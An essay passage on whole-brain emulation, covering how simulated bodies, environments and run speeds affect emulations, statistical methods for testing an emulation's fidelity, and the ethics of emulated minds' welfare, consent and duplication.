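The body has to grow along with the brain. A simulator of an adult body can use a fixed skeleton with muscles already attached to nerves. In an embryo, motor neurons must send axons to muscles that are still forming, and the muscles affect how many of those neurons survive. Removing a limb bud from a chick embryo reduces the number of motor neurons that survive on that side of the spinal cord. A simulated fetus with crude or missing legs could develop an abnormal spinal cord even if the model's rules for neurons were perfect.

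Movement also creates sensory input. When a fetus kicks, it feels its leg stretch and its foot meet the wall of the womb. A recording of pressure from another pregnancy wouldn't match its kicks, so the simulated womb, like the woman's kitchen, has to respond to movement in a closed loop.

### Speed and upbringing

An emulation's speed relative to the outside world doesn't matter to its inhabitant if everything in its surroundings runs at the same speed. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest slowing the surroundings to match a slow emulation, which also reduces the computing power they need. At one thousandth of normal speed, the woman's tea would cool and her clocks would run as usual from her point of view. But each day of her life would take

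1,000 days / 365 ≈ 2.7 years

of ours, and a conversation with anyone outside would be almost impossible. If she paused for one second before answering a question, her visitor would wait nearly 17 minutes.

Running an emulated child at ten times normal speed would shorten an eighteen-year childhood to 1.8 years, but living carers would seem ten times slower to the child. A sentence that takes three seconds to say would last half a minute. A voice with a pitch of 200 hertz would drop to 20, about the lowest pitch that people can hear. Software could correct the pitch and play the sentence at a speed that sounds normal to the child once the carer had finished it, but the child would still wait half a minute to hear it. A carer who returned the child's smile after half a second would seem to take five seconds, and an infant may not connect the carer's smile with its own after that long.

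One solution is to use emulated carers who run at the child's speed. Another is to slow the child to normal speed whenever a living carer is present. Suppose this happens for two hours of each day the child experiences, and the other 22 hours run ten times faster. One of the child's days then takes

2 + 22/10 = 4.2 hours

so the child lives through about 5.7 days for each of ours, and the childhood takes a little over three years. A carer who worked eight hours a day could be there for four of those days. But if the carer took a two-week holiday, the child would go 80 days without seeing them. Two hours of company a day is also very little for an infant. With twelve hours, the childhood would take nearly ten years, and most of the benefit of running faster would be gone.

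Robot bodies cause a further problem, because nobody can speed up the physical world. To an emulation running at ten times normal speed, a cup that falls off a table seems to take ten times as long to land. Since the distance an object falls is proportional to the square of the time, this looks like gravity at one hundredth of its normal strength. A mind that learned to catch things under normal simulated gravity would reach for the cup far too early.

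### Isolated worlds, linked worlds, robots and recordings

An isolated virtual world has no live connection to ours, so builders can run it at any speed, pause it, save it together with the emulation, and start many runs from exactly the same situation. This suits ensembles, forecasts, and much of the development and testing of a capable mind. But everything in the world, including other people, has to be modeled. A forecast of whether a negotiator will accept an offer depends on how accurately the person making the offer is simulated, and builders may also need to vary that person between runs. Someone continuing their life as an emulation would lose everyone they know if the isolation were permanent.

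A virtual world linked to ours lets emulated people stay in touch with their relatives. An emulation could live in a simulated home and exchange letters with them, or talk to them by video if it runs at close to normal speed. An emulation hired for office work would also need a link, although an adequate room and a screen might be enough for the job. Links don't suit large ensembles. If each of 900 emulated patients had a one-hour call with the same husband, he would spend more than 22 forty-hour weeks on the phone. In the later calls, he would also be reacting to what he had heard in the earlier ones.

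A robot body suits physical work and lets an emulated person be in the same room as others. The real world supplies its own physics, lighting and smells, so nobody has to simulate them, but the robot needs sensors good enough to detect them. The emulation also has to run at least as fast as real time. Each additional run needs another robot, and no two runs face exactly the same conditions.

A working robot doesn't prove that its brain model is right. *Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot Driven by the Neural Circuits* describes a legged robot controlled by a simulated worm nervous system. Real worms have no legs, so the designers had to devise the link between the worm's neurons and the robot's movements, and that link may explain some of the robot's success.

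The easiest surroundings to provide are replayed recordings, which give the emulation the same sights and sounds whatever it does. They are useful for early tests because builders can give the emulation the input that a real brain received and compare the two responses. Recordings work best for input that the emulation's actions wouldn't change, such as a piece of music.

Recordings work much worse when the original input depended on what the animal did. In the zebrafish recording used for ZAPBench, electrodes detected the fish's attempts to swim, and the moving patterns around it changed in response. If researchers replay those patterns to an emulated fish that tries to swim when the real one rested, it will see the scene stay still. That mismatch alone may make its behaviour depart from the real fish's. For a forecast, builders could replay recorded input up to the moment of a decision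 and then switch to a closed loop, in which the surroundings respond to the emulation. Recordings could supply music and films to an emulated person or a growing child, but not the everyday experiences that depend on what they do.

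## Testing whether an emulation is faithful

How faithful an emulation has to be depends on what it is for. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026), a paper on simulators that learn how the world behaves, borrows the engineering principle that certifiers should ask whether a simulator is accurate enough for a declared use, rather than whether it is as realistic as possible. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug will stop an emulated patient's seizures can ignore whether the patient's sister would recognize the emulation as her, but this matters if the patient hopes to go on living as the emulation.

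It makes sense to start with tests that are quick and easy to repeat, before those that take years or need help from the person's family.

### Predicting activity the builders held back

The usual first test is to fit a model to part of a recording and see how well it predicts the rest. Even a perfect model couldn't match the recording exactly, because a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same input, and the instruments add errors. The highest score a perfect model could get is called the noise ceiling.

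To find it, researchers show the animal the same thing twice. Suppose each recording of a neuron consists of a repeatable signal with variance S and independent noise with variance N, and the two recordings correlate at 0.6:

S / (S + N) = 0.6

A model that predicted the signal exactly would add no noise of its own, so it would correlate with either recording at

√(S / (S + N)) = √0.6 ≈ 0.77

A model that scores 0.54 has therefore reached 0.54 / 0.77, or about 70 percent, of the attainable score. The same result is lower as a share of the variance a model could explain, at 0.54² / 0.6, or about 49 percent.

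The ceiling of 0.77 applies to a model that predicts the neuron's average response, but an emulation produces individual runs. If all the noise comes from the neuron, one run of a perfect emulation differs from a recording as much as a second recording does. It would correlate with the recording at only 0.6, so a score of 0.54 would be 90 percent of the maximum. If all the noise comes from the microscope, the ceiling stays at 0.77. The judge can avoid this problem by averaging many runs of the emulation before comparing it with the recording.

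A ceiling can also be wrong. If the animal was alert in one session and drowsy in the other, the recordings agree less, which lowers the ceiling and makes a mediocre model look better than it is. A model that also receives the activity of other neurons might exceed the ceiling, since that activity could indicate that the animal was drowsy.

Linssen and Koene would compare individual neurons as well as statistics of the whole network, such as the intervals between spikes, the correlations between neurons, and the complexity of the response to a stimulus. They warn that overly long time steps in the computation can make neurons fire in artificial synchrony. Rerunning the emulation with shorter steps can reveal this error without any biological data, because the synchrony gradually disappears as the steps get shorter.

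An emulation that passes these tests behaves normally under conditions like those in the recordings. But a model that predicts each neuron's activity only from that neuron's own past activity can also do well, as the zebrafish forecasts showed.

### Disturbing the brain

Recordings alone can't always show whether a model captures the right causal relationships. Evaluators can test this by activating or silencing neurons in a living animal and comparing the results with the model's predictions. They should choose neurons that the builders did not manipulate when fitting the model.

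A faulty model could still pass if judges silence only one neuron at a time. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to make a fish flee, but the model triggers the escape through a third. Silencing one of the two changes nothing in the fish or the model. Silencing both exposes the mistake, because the fish stays put and the model flees. However, the worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs and the fly's 140,000 form nearly 10 billion, so judges can test only a sample.

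In people, judges would mostly have to rely on milder disturbances such as drugs. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), which concerns language models that stand in for people in experiments, explains how such comparisons can mislead. Suppose a drug slowed volunteers' reactions by 30 milliseconds on average, with a standard error of 10. Even if the emulations slow down by exactly 30, the judge can't show that they agree with people to within less than

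1.645 × 10 ≈ 16 milliseconds

because the human result is itself that uncertain. (The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a model.) If the judge allows a difference of 20 milliseconds, accurate emulations pass and emulations on which the drug has no effect fail. If the judge allows 50, both pass, since 30 + 16 is still less than 50. Judges should therefore fix the margin in advance and report whether a model with no response would have passed too.

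### Acting in a closed loop

Zanichelli and colleagues describe an "embodied Turing test" proposed by Zador and others. A virtual animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's, for example in how an artificial beaver builds a dam or a simulated fly takes evasive action in flight. The test doesn't measure what happens inside the brain, and so far it is more a concept than a benchmark.

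A pass would show that the brain, body and surroundings work together in the situations tested, but not how much the brain model contributed, as Eon's fly illustrates. Carboncopies Foundation would therefore also examine the activity inside the brain model, including when the fly isn't performing a task. One of its questions is whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a real fly, in which a ring of neurons tracks the direction the fly is facing. A judge could turn the virtual fly by 90 degrees and check whether the activity moves about a quarter of the way round the ring.

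The foundation also insists that an emulation should be judged by how closely it matches the original, not by how well it performs. If an emulated rat learns a maze in half the time the original needed, that makes it a worse emulation. Linssen and Koene likewise argue that an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

A test of faithfulness should also check whether the emulation makes the same kind of mistake as the original. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), which compares people with language models that imitate them, sorts answers to trick questions into correct, intuitive and other. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, which is the intuitive answer, but it costs 5. If the original says 10 cents and the emulation says 30, both are wrong, but they have made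 different mistakes.

The simulated environment needs checking too. According to *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, a simulated world has to respond correctly to the actions that the system under test chooses. If an emulated mouse digs where no real mouse dug during the experiments, its behaviour from then on depends on an untested model of soil.

### Learning over long periods

Most of the tests so far last seconds or minutes, so an emulation whose synapses never change could pass them. The judge can detect such an emulation by teaching it a list of words and asking for them again after a night's sleep.

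An emulation that learns too easily is also faulty, because new memories may overwrite old ones. Judges therefore have to test old skills along with new ones, and some faults take years to show. Suppose that, beyond normal forgetting, an emulation loses 0.1 percent of its remaining memories each day. The share left is

- after a week: 0.999^7 ≈ 99.3 percent
- after a year: 0.999^365 ≈ 69 percent
- after ten years: 0.999^3,650 ≈ 2.6 percent

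A week of testing would almost certainly miss this. A fast emulation could live through ten years in less real time, but the judge would still need to know how much a person normally keeps over ten years. Mice are more practical because they live only two or three years. Researchers could follow one group of mice for life and compare them with emulations of other mice from the same strain. This would test whether the emulations age and learn like mice in general, but not whether each one develops as its original would have, because a destructive scan kills the original.

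### Recognizing one individual

For the same reason, a judge who wants to know whether an emulation matches a particular person has to test that person before the scan. In one method, a line-up, the judge gives the original and 99 other people a long series of tests, then gives the emulation the same tests and checks whose results are closest to its own. An emulation with nothing of the original in it would match the original about one time in a hundred. The other 99 should be siblings, colleagues and people of similar age, because language and education alone can distinguish many strangers.

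An emulation can pass a line-up by copying only a few distinctive features. For example, an emulated fly might walk as straight as its original but otherwise behave like an average fly. The judge can check for this by leaving out the most distinctive results and seeing whether the emulation still matches its original.

A good emulation will remember the tests the original took before the scan, so it is hard to tell whether the emulation is answering a question as the original would or recalling the earlier answer. These recent memories also make a stricter test of memory possible. Before the scan, the original could learn twenty random four-digit numbers, each paired with a picture, and leave the only list in a sealed envelope. The chance of guessing any one number is 1 in 10,000, so an emulation that recalls most of them must have got them from the brain, which a model built from letters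 and diaries could not do. But recalling numbers learned shortly before the scan is only weak evidence that childhood memories survived, because the brain may store old and recent memories differently.

With so many tests, even a perfect emulation will fail some. *Imperfectly Imperfect* notes that, without a statistical correction, about one in twenty of its comparisons would show a difference even if the emulation were perfect. A battery of 100 such tests would produce about five false alarms. Linssen and Koene also want to check that the tests are reliable, for example by splitting each into halves and comparing the results. If the original's scores vary a lot from week to week, nobody can expect the emulation's scores to match them closely.

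### The personalised Turing test

After a destructive scan, the original can't take part in a personalised Turing test, so the judge would have to use answers recorded beforehand. A wife, for example, would see two answers to each question, one from her husband and one from his emulation, and try to pick her husband's. If she can't tell them apart, she will be right about half the time. Asking her to choose is better than asking whether she accepts the emulation, because she may badly want to accept it.

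A short test proves little. If she is right about 11 of 20 pairs, her true success rate could be anywhere from about 34 to 74 percent. To show that it is below 55 percent takes about

1.645² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 270 pairs

even if she gets exactly half of them right.

Passing shows that the emulation's answers convince someone who knew the husband well, at least on the questions asked. A language model trained on the couple's messages might also pass, so the test should include answers from one, and perhaps from his brother. If the wife can't pick these out either, the questions are too easy.

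An accurate emulation could also fail the test. Linssen and Koene expect that being uploaded would change a person's needs, goals and personality, so the husband's emulation might give a new answer about death because he now has a different reason to think about it. They suggest testing immediately after the upload, before such changes build up.

### Scoring a distribution

When the original could have acted in several ways, the judge has to score probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. The judge can check this by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities and counting how often the events occurred.

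Uninformative forecasts can also be calibrated. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 10 percent risk of relapse and the other half have a 50 percent risk. A model that assigns every patient a 30 percent risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the high-risk patients from the low-risk ones.

To detect this, judges can use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score. The model reports a probability p, the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is (p − o)². If the true probability is q, the average penalty is

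q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

This is smallest when p equals q. In the clinic, the average penalty is 0.21 for the model that gives everyone 30 percent and 0.17 for one that gives each patient's true risk.

The absolute error, |p − o|, is not a proper scoring rule, because forecasters can lower their average error by reporting a probability they don't believe. If an event has a true probability of 30 percent, a forecast of 30 percent has an average error of 0.42, but a forecast of zero has an average error of 0.30. The measure used in the zebrafish forecasts has this weakness.

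If the probabilities are estimated by counting runs in an ensemble, sampling error worsens the Brier score by an average of q(1 − q) / m, where m is the number of runs. For the same event, ten runs add 0.021 to the score and 1,000 runs add almost nothing. A judge who ignores this may prefer a worse emulation because it was run more times.

Brier scores work for events that the judge can name in advance. To compare whole courses of behaviour, the judge can mix runs of the emulation with repeated runs of the original and see whether a person or a trained program can tell them apart. The judge should show the runs in batches. Suppose a rat turns left at a junction half the time and its emulation always turns left. Each emulated run looks natural on its own, but in batches of ten runs, the real rat would turn left every time in only about one batch in 1,000.

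*Imperfectly Imperfect* uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare people's answers with the models'. This can be read as the average amount of information one observation gives about which of two sources it came from. It ranges from 0 bits, if the sources behave identically, to 1 bit, if a single observation always identifies the source. For the rat and its emulation, it is about 0.31 bits per turn.

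### A life happens only once

Researchers can put a rat in the same maze fifty times, although the rat learns the maze as it repeats the test. The most important events in a human life don't repeat. If a woman left her husband, that outcome is consistent with both a model that gave it a 90 percent chance and one that gave it a 20 percent chance.

Short tasks are the easiest to repeat, although people learn and get bored even during these. A volunteer can make hundreds of small bets or react to hundreds of flashes, and the results show how much that person varies from one moment to the next. The results are good evidence about habits and reaction times, but much weaker evidence about whether someone would leave a marriage.

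Running many copies of an emulation from one saved state shows very precisely how the emulation varies, but not whether the original brain varied in the same way. It is more useful for comparing an emulation that needs little computing power with a detailed one. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) warns that a simplified model can be faithful to the detailed simulation it came from and still fail to reproduce signals measured in real brains. Both standards are imperfect, since the detailed simulation contains assumptions and the measurements are partial.

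Identical twins provide a rough upper limit on how much two runs of the same emulation should differ. Twins have had different experiences since before birth, so they should differ more than two runs that separated yesterday. If the runs already disagree about politics as often as twins do, something is wrong with the emulation. But this comparison can't show that an emulation varies too little.

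Pooling many people would probably be more informative. A judge could collect one important decision from each of 1,000 people and score a model's forecasts of all of them. This tests the method rather than any one person's model. The people must go on living after the builders collect their data, so the test suits statistical predictors fitted to living people but not emulations made by destructive scanning, which kills the original.

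### Emulations that start at birth or earlier

An emulation that begins at birth or earlier has no adult original, so the judge can only compare the result with the range of variation among people.

Falling within the normal range is a poor test by itself. If the judge accepts the middle 90 percent of people on each of 20 unrelated measures, only

0.9^20 ≈ 12 percent

of healthy people would pass them all. A model that produced someone average in every respect would pass easily, although hardly anyone is like that.

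A better test would be to grow many emulations from genomes sampled from the population and compare their scores with those of real people. On each measure, about a tenth of the emulations should fall in each decile of the real population. Traits should also correlate as they do in people, so *Imperfectly Imperfect* compares these correlations as well as the traits themselves. Emulations grown from a single genome should differ about as much as identical twins do.

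A model could pass all of these tests and still be wrong about which genes and experiences lead to which adults. Known cases would help to expose such errors. For example, if a mutation causes deafness in people, an emulated child with that mutation should be deaf.

### Standards and benchmarks

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that brain emulation lacks standard evaluation criteria. For their 2025 report, they rated existing models from 0 to 3 on what the text calls ten dimensions, although the table lists eleven:

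| Dimension | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | None | Complex behaviour that emerges from interacting systems |
| Personality | None | A complete profile |
| Range of situations | No behaviour | Behaviour outside familiar situations |
| Learning | None | Over years |
| Connections | Random or artificial | A complete, verified connectome |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body |
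| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and pruning |
| Neuron model | (None given) | Several compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | None or very coarse | Microseconds or faster |

No model scored highly on every dimension. The ratings show what a model leaves out, but most of them describe which features it includes, not how well it matches a brain. A model can get full marks for plasticity even if its rule for changing synapses is completely wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues present the dimensions only as a hint of the benchmarks the field needs. They would like a suite of tests that measures how well a model predicts activity, responds to disturbances, and controls a body.

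Linssen and Koene also find no agreed set of tests for either networks or behaviour. They want legal and ethical standards to include a recommended minimum set, but they think even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity.

Researchers can get around the lack of a known right answer by making artificial brain tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed this in 2008 under the name "phantom datasets." A program grows a network of virtual neurons and produces images of virtual slices, and researchers then test whether their methods can recover the network from the images. *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, which Carboncopies Foundation presented at a neuroscience conference in November 2025, is a competition based on this idea. Entrants receive data from a synthetic circuit and try to rebuild it. The organizers know what the circuit does, and Carboncopies Foundation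 says the most important part of the evaluation is whether the rebuilt version still does it. They also compare its connections with the true ones. Other measures listed for BrainGenix, the foundation's software platform, include the mix of neuron types and how closely the firing patterns correlate.

This is a good way to find out where a method goes wrong, because the organizers can trace every error. However, synthetic tissue contains only what its designers thought to include. If real memories depend on something they left out, a method that ignores it could win the competition and still fail on a real brain. Lueckmann and colleagues' 2026 simulated fish has the same strength and limit when used to test methods that fit models to recorded activity.

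Other work from 2026 suggests that general standards will take time to develop. The survey *From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins* lists benchmarks, evaluation protocols and measuring uncertainty when the data are incomplete among the open problems. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* recommends that benchmarks report the task, the reference, the quantity measured, the fitting procedure and the computing load, because the ranking of models can depend on such choices.

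Brain-Score, the most developed suite of tests, covers only parts of what a brain does. MIT runs it with the Swiss university EPFL, and it compares AI models of vision and language with brain activity and human choices across dozens of datasets. A good score can also mislead. An August 2026 conference paper by Marin Dujmović and colleagues, which MIT lists among the work on Brain-Score, concerns one of the suite's tests of Gestalt perception, the ability to see separate parts as a whole. The paper's title states that networks that do well on the test do not support human-like Gestalt processing.

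## Protecting the welfare of what is emulated

Even if an emulated mouse passed every test of its activity and behaviour, its builders would not know whether it feels pain when someone pinches its tail. They would still have to decide how to treat it. Choices that seem purely technical, such as how many runs to make and how fast to run them, also affect how much suffering there could be.

### Whether an emulation could suffer

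The argument that an emulation could suffer usually rests on functionalism, the view that a state is pain because of its role in the mind, which is to be caused by injury and to lead to distress, fear and attempts to escape. On this view, anything with the right organization could feel pain, whatever it is made of. Functionalists require the right internal states as well as the right behaviour, as Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism*. An emulation is meant to reproduce those internal states, so a functionalist has little reason to deny that a faithful one could suffer.

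*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Tyler Bancroft, who reaches a similar conclusion from physics. Neuroscientists generally take consciousness to be a product of the brain. Brain cells obey physical laws, so mathematics can describe them to any precision, and a computer can solve the equations. Bancroft concludes only that a simulated brain might be conscious. This caution is right, because the argument shows that a computer could calculate what a brain does, and calculating a process does not always reproduce it. For example, a simulated storm gets nobody wet, although a simulated pocket calculator really does add. The dispute is largely about whether pain is more like wetness or addition, and nobody knows how to test that.

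In *Can Computers Think?*, the philosopher John Searle describes a view he opposes and calls strong AI. On this view, anything that runs the right program with the right inputs and outputs has a mind, even a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills. That sounds absurd, but the idea that a brain made of wet cells can think might also sound absurd to someone who had never encountered one.

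Eric Mandelbaum, whose objections Chomanski summarizes, suggests that consciousness might depend on how brains convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If only the pattern of these conversions matters, an emulation could include it by modelling more of the chemistry, and only simpler emulations would lack it. But if consciousness depends on the actual chemicals, no software would be conscious, however detailed.

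In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. They argue that some possible AIs would not differ from human beings in any relevant way, and so would deserve similar consideration. Someone who thinks that chemistry matters will reply that an emulation does differ. But the argument requires critics to explain why that difference is relevant, and saying "it's only software" doesn't explain it.

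### Sandberg's principle and the cost of caution

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for treating virtual animals while their moral status is uncertain. Under this principle, researchers should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the animal it copies, and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge, *Great suffering software!*). In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg allows exceptions if there is "countervailing evidence," such as internal electrical activity that is unlike the real animal's or that resembles an epileptic seizure, though he finds the seizure case more worrying.

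He is right to worry, because unusual activity is ambiguous. It suggests that a model has no experiences if its neurons fire at random, but in a nearly accurate emulation it could mean that the emulated animal is in a worse state than any a healthy mouse experiences.

Under the principle, researchers who say that an emulated mouse is accurate enough to replace a real one in a pain study can't easily say that it is too crude to feel pain. But the principle requires no more protection than the original would receive. Ars Technica points out that even strict laboratory standards place few restrictions on experiments with invertebrates, so emulated worms and flies would get little protection.

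Caution also has drawbacks, some of them for animals. One purpose of emulating animals is to experiment on fewer live ones. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes a 2013 talk in which Sandberg noted that building accurate emulations will probably require animal experiments. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* considers whether sparing animals later could justify those experiments. If an emulated mouse matters exactly as much as a real one, replacing a real mouse with an emulated one has no moral benefit, and the animal deaths involved in developing the emulation achieved very little.

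A probability gives a different answer. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that emulated mice feel pain as real mice do. (The figure is only an illustration.) Replacing 100 mice with 100 runs then reduces the expected number of animals in pain from 100 to 30. But runs are easy to repeat, and with 1,000 of them the expected number is

1,000 × 0.3 = 300

which is worse than using the live mice. The break-even point is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3 runs for each mouse replaced. The average also hides a gamble, because the runs probably all feel pain or none do. The laboratory would be accepting a 30 percent chance of having hurt 1,000 mice.

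It therefore seems best to follow Sandberg's principle when deciding how to care for an emulated mouse, and to use a probability when choosing between the emulation and a live animal.

Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, imagines two pest exterminators about to gas a sealed building when one hears what may be knocking. The other replies that they needn't wait, since they aren't sure anyone is inside. That reasoning is obviously reckless, and Bostrom concludes that uncertainty about digital minds calls for precautions, especially easy and inexpensive ones. The story is less helpful when precautions take much longer. Checking a building takes ten minutes, whereas caring for a damaged human emulation could take decades.

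### Consent and childhood

An adult can read about the risks, set conditions and agree to a scan, and the emulation will remember agreeing. But the volunteer could not have known what being emulated is like, and the emulation has to live with the result, so the agreement should count as permission to start the emulation, not to continue it. If the builders start 900 runs, they need to give the person in each run a way to withdraw.

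Sandberg's chapter *Being Nice to Software Animals and Babies* (2014) discusses two kinds of emulation that can't consent, one scanned from a newborn and one developed from an embryo model. Parents could agree to the scanning of a newborn who has died. Parental consent normally protects a child because parents can refuse whatever would leave the child worse off. In this case the alternative is no further life for the child, so grieving parents might accept almost any risk. With an embryo model, there is no child to consider until the simulation begins.

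The worst problem with emulated infants is that the early ones would probably be impaired. In a 2003 passage quoted by Gizmodo, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger compared the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. He argued that no ethics committee should approve such a project, and that the machines would have nobody to represent them on one.

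Testing a rule of brain growth on an emulated infant means seeing how the child turns out. If builders tried 20 candidate rules and ran one child under each to the age of ten, they would simulate 200 years of childhood, and perhaps 19 of the 20 children would be impaired. Testing the rules on emulated animals first would reduce the number of candidates, but some faults would show only in a child learning to talk. The risk to these children is a strong reason not to start from a newborn or an embryo if an adult volunteer would serve the purpose.

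Builders who go ahead would also take on a parent's duties for about eighteen subjective years, while a research grant might last five years. They should therefore have the money, computers and carers for the whole childhood before they begin, and have arranged for someone else to take over if the company fails.

Some of these questions have already come up with BabyX, a simulated 18-month-old built by the company Soul Machines. BabyX has a lifelike face and body and neural network models of some processes in an infant's brain, but it isn't an emulation, since nobody scanned a child to make it. It can see and hear the user, learn words and remember events, and it smiles, cries and gets frustrated. Its developers argue that because these emotions come from a model of the emotional circuits in mammals' brains, they raise moral questions that don't arise for an avatar with simple rules for when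 to cry. An accurate emulation of an infant would raise the same questions much more forcefully.

The developers also favour restrictions because people who get used to mistreating a realistic baby may treat real ones worse, a concern that applies even if BabyX feels nothing. Research on violent video games has produced inconsistent results on whether such habits carry over. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg making a related point about mice, that someone who pinches a simulated tail acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real one.

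Still, an infant who never became upset would not have been well cared for. Children learn partly by failing at things, and BabyX's developers don't count ordinary frustration as mistreatment. They also accept brief experiments such as the still-face test, in which a carer looks at a baby without reacting and the researchers stop early if the baby becomes too distressed. Operators of an emulated infant could remove its frustration by changing a few numbers, but if they did so every time, the child might never learn to cope with it.

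### Whether a predictor has experiences

A forecaster can avoid these problems by using a statistical predictor instead of an emulation, but only if the predictor has no experiences of its own. A table of relapse rates by age surely has none, but a network trained to reproduce all the internal activity of a running emulation might have the same experiences as the emulation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, uses the term "nonperson predicate" for a test that separates such cases. For any given program, the test returns either "not a person" or "don't know." It must never return "not a person" for a person. Returning "don't know" for a harmless program is always safe, but the test is only useful if it returns "not a person" for some of them.

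A welfare test can easily clear simple programs, such as those that only look up numbers in a table, but forecasters want to clear the models that predict people best. To predict sentence by sentence how a woman will respond to the news that she has cancer, a model may have to work out what she would believe, remember and fear. Nobody knows how much of this a program can compute before it contains someone who feels that fear.

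Asking the program whether it is suffering doesn't help. A language model trained on a sad person's diary will write that it is sad, whether or not it feels anything, because the diarist would have written that. A predictor that outputs only "30 percent" gives no report of distress, but it may have done a great deal of computation to produce that number.

Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* argues that the algorithm a mind implements matters more than its physical features. But the builders of a trained network often don't know what algorithm it implements. One of the few clear cases is the zebrafish model that predicts each neuron's activity only from that neuron's past activity. If experience requires the parts of a brain to affect one another, this model can't have experiences, even though it forecasts about as well as its competitors.

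To protect welfare, a forecaster should choose the model that keeps the least of the person's inner workings and still gives good probabilities. But a model that leaves out the mechanism behind the person's behavior is most likely to fail in unfamiliar situations. Even a good nonperson predicate, a test that identifies computations that are not people, would not be enough to protect emulated laboratory animals, since a mouse is not a person but can still suffer.

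### Whether copies multiply suffering

If a forecaster runs an emulated patient 900 times and she has a painful relapse in 270 of the runs, it matters a great deal whether the 270 relapses are 270 times as bad as one.

In *Quantity of Experience*, Bostrom argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, a thesis he calls Duplication. The alternative, Unification, is that there is only one experience. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, which Bostrom finds implausible. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain, because an identical pain would already exist elsewhere. This second argument is more damaging to Unification because it applies to ordinary torture as well as to the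 copying of emulations.

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, considers good lives instead of pain. In the paper's example, a computer could continue the life of Alice, a terminally ill 21-year-old, after a brain scan. It could run the same happy life many times, or run the lives of many different patients once each. Kent describes two intuitions. "Replication futility" means that repeating Alice's life adds no value beyond running it once. "Replication inferiority" means that the repeats are worth less than the lives of different people. Kent finds it hard to escape the feeling that a billion identical Alices are less worth creating than a billion individuals. This is compatible with Duplication, because someone can believe every Alice is conscious and still see no point in the repeats.

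It would be risky to apply these intuitions to suffering. Creating a billion Alices seems wrong partly because all the lives go to her instead of to other people. A second identical hour of agony is bad for reasons unrelated to variety, and knowing that someone else had already had the same hour wouldn't comfort the person in it.

Kent also questions whether one copy clearly differs from several, since we could think of a single computer as two by imagining every wire split down the middle. Bostrom has a good answer. An imaginary line changes nothing, because if something blocked one half of a wire, the current would flow through the other half. But if insulation separates the two halves throughout the machine, each half can respond to its own input, and there are two computers. Bostrom therefore thinks that the second experience begins once the insulation is in place.

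This helps determine how many emulations a piece of hardware is running. A machine that performs each basic operation twice and immediately merges the results is running one emulation, while two complete machines that compute everything in parallel are running two, even if one is only a backup. If only part of the circuit is duplicated, but that part is large enough and the copies run separately for long enough, Bostrom thinks part of the experience occurs twice.

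For most ensembles the dispute makes little difference. Unification merges only experiences that are exactly alike, and runs with different noise diverge within a fraction of a second. Kent argues that if identical lives add no value, lives that differ only in a slight shade of red can add hardly any. But the patient's relapses would differ much more. In one she is alone at night and in another her husband calls an ambulance, so they should count as close to 270 relapses.

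The two views differ on exact replays, but builders can mostly avoid these. If they record a painful run in enough detail the first time, nobody has to repeat it with the same random seed to look at another group of neurons.

### Boredom, isolation and deception

People can hallucinate after days with almost nothing to see or hear, so an empty virtual room may be cruel as well as bad for the experiment. Sandberg suggested in his talk that even a world like *Second Life* might be too boring, and that builders would then have to improve it.

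High speed can make neglect much worse. Ars Technica mentions emulations that run a million times faster than a brain. If an operator left one alone in a room for a 60-hour weekend, it would experience

60 × 1,000,000 / (24 × 365) ≈ 6,800 years

of solitude. Even at ten times normal speed, the weekend would last 25 days. Builders should therefore limit time alone in subjective hours, and the program should pause itself when the limit is reached. An emulation that runs too slowly has a different problem, because it can't keep up with its friends. Sandberg has raised the question of whether human emulations have a right to run in real time.

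Company is hard to provide in an isolated world. Kent concedes that a person alone in a simulation would probably be miserable, and so imagines a world where Alice seems to meet many other people. But if those people are only convincing puppets, she is wrong about nearly everyone she loves, and some would say that such a life has no value however happy she is. Kent's alternative is to emulate a whole community, which removes the deception about other people but makes the builders responsible for everyone in it.

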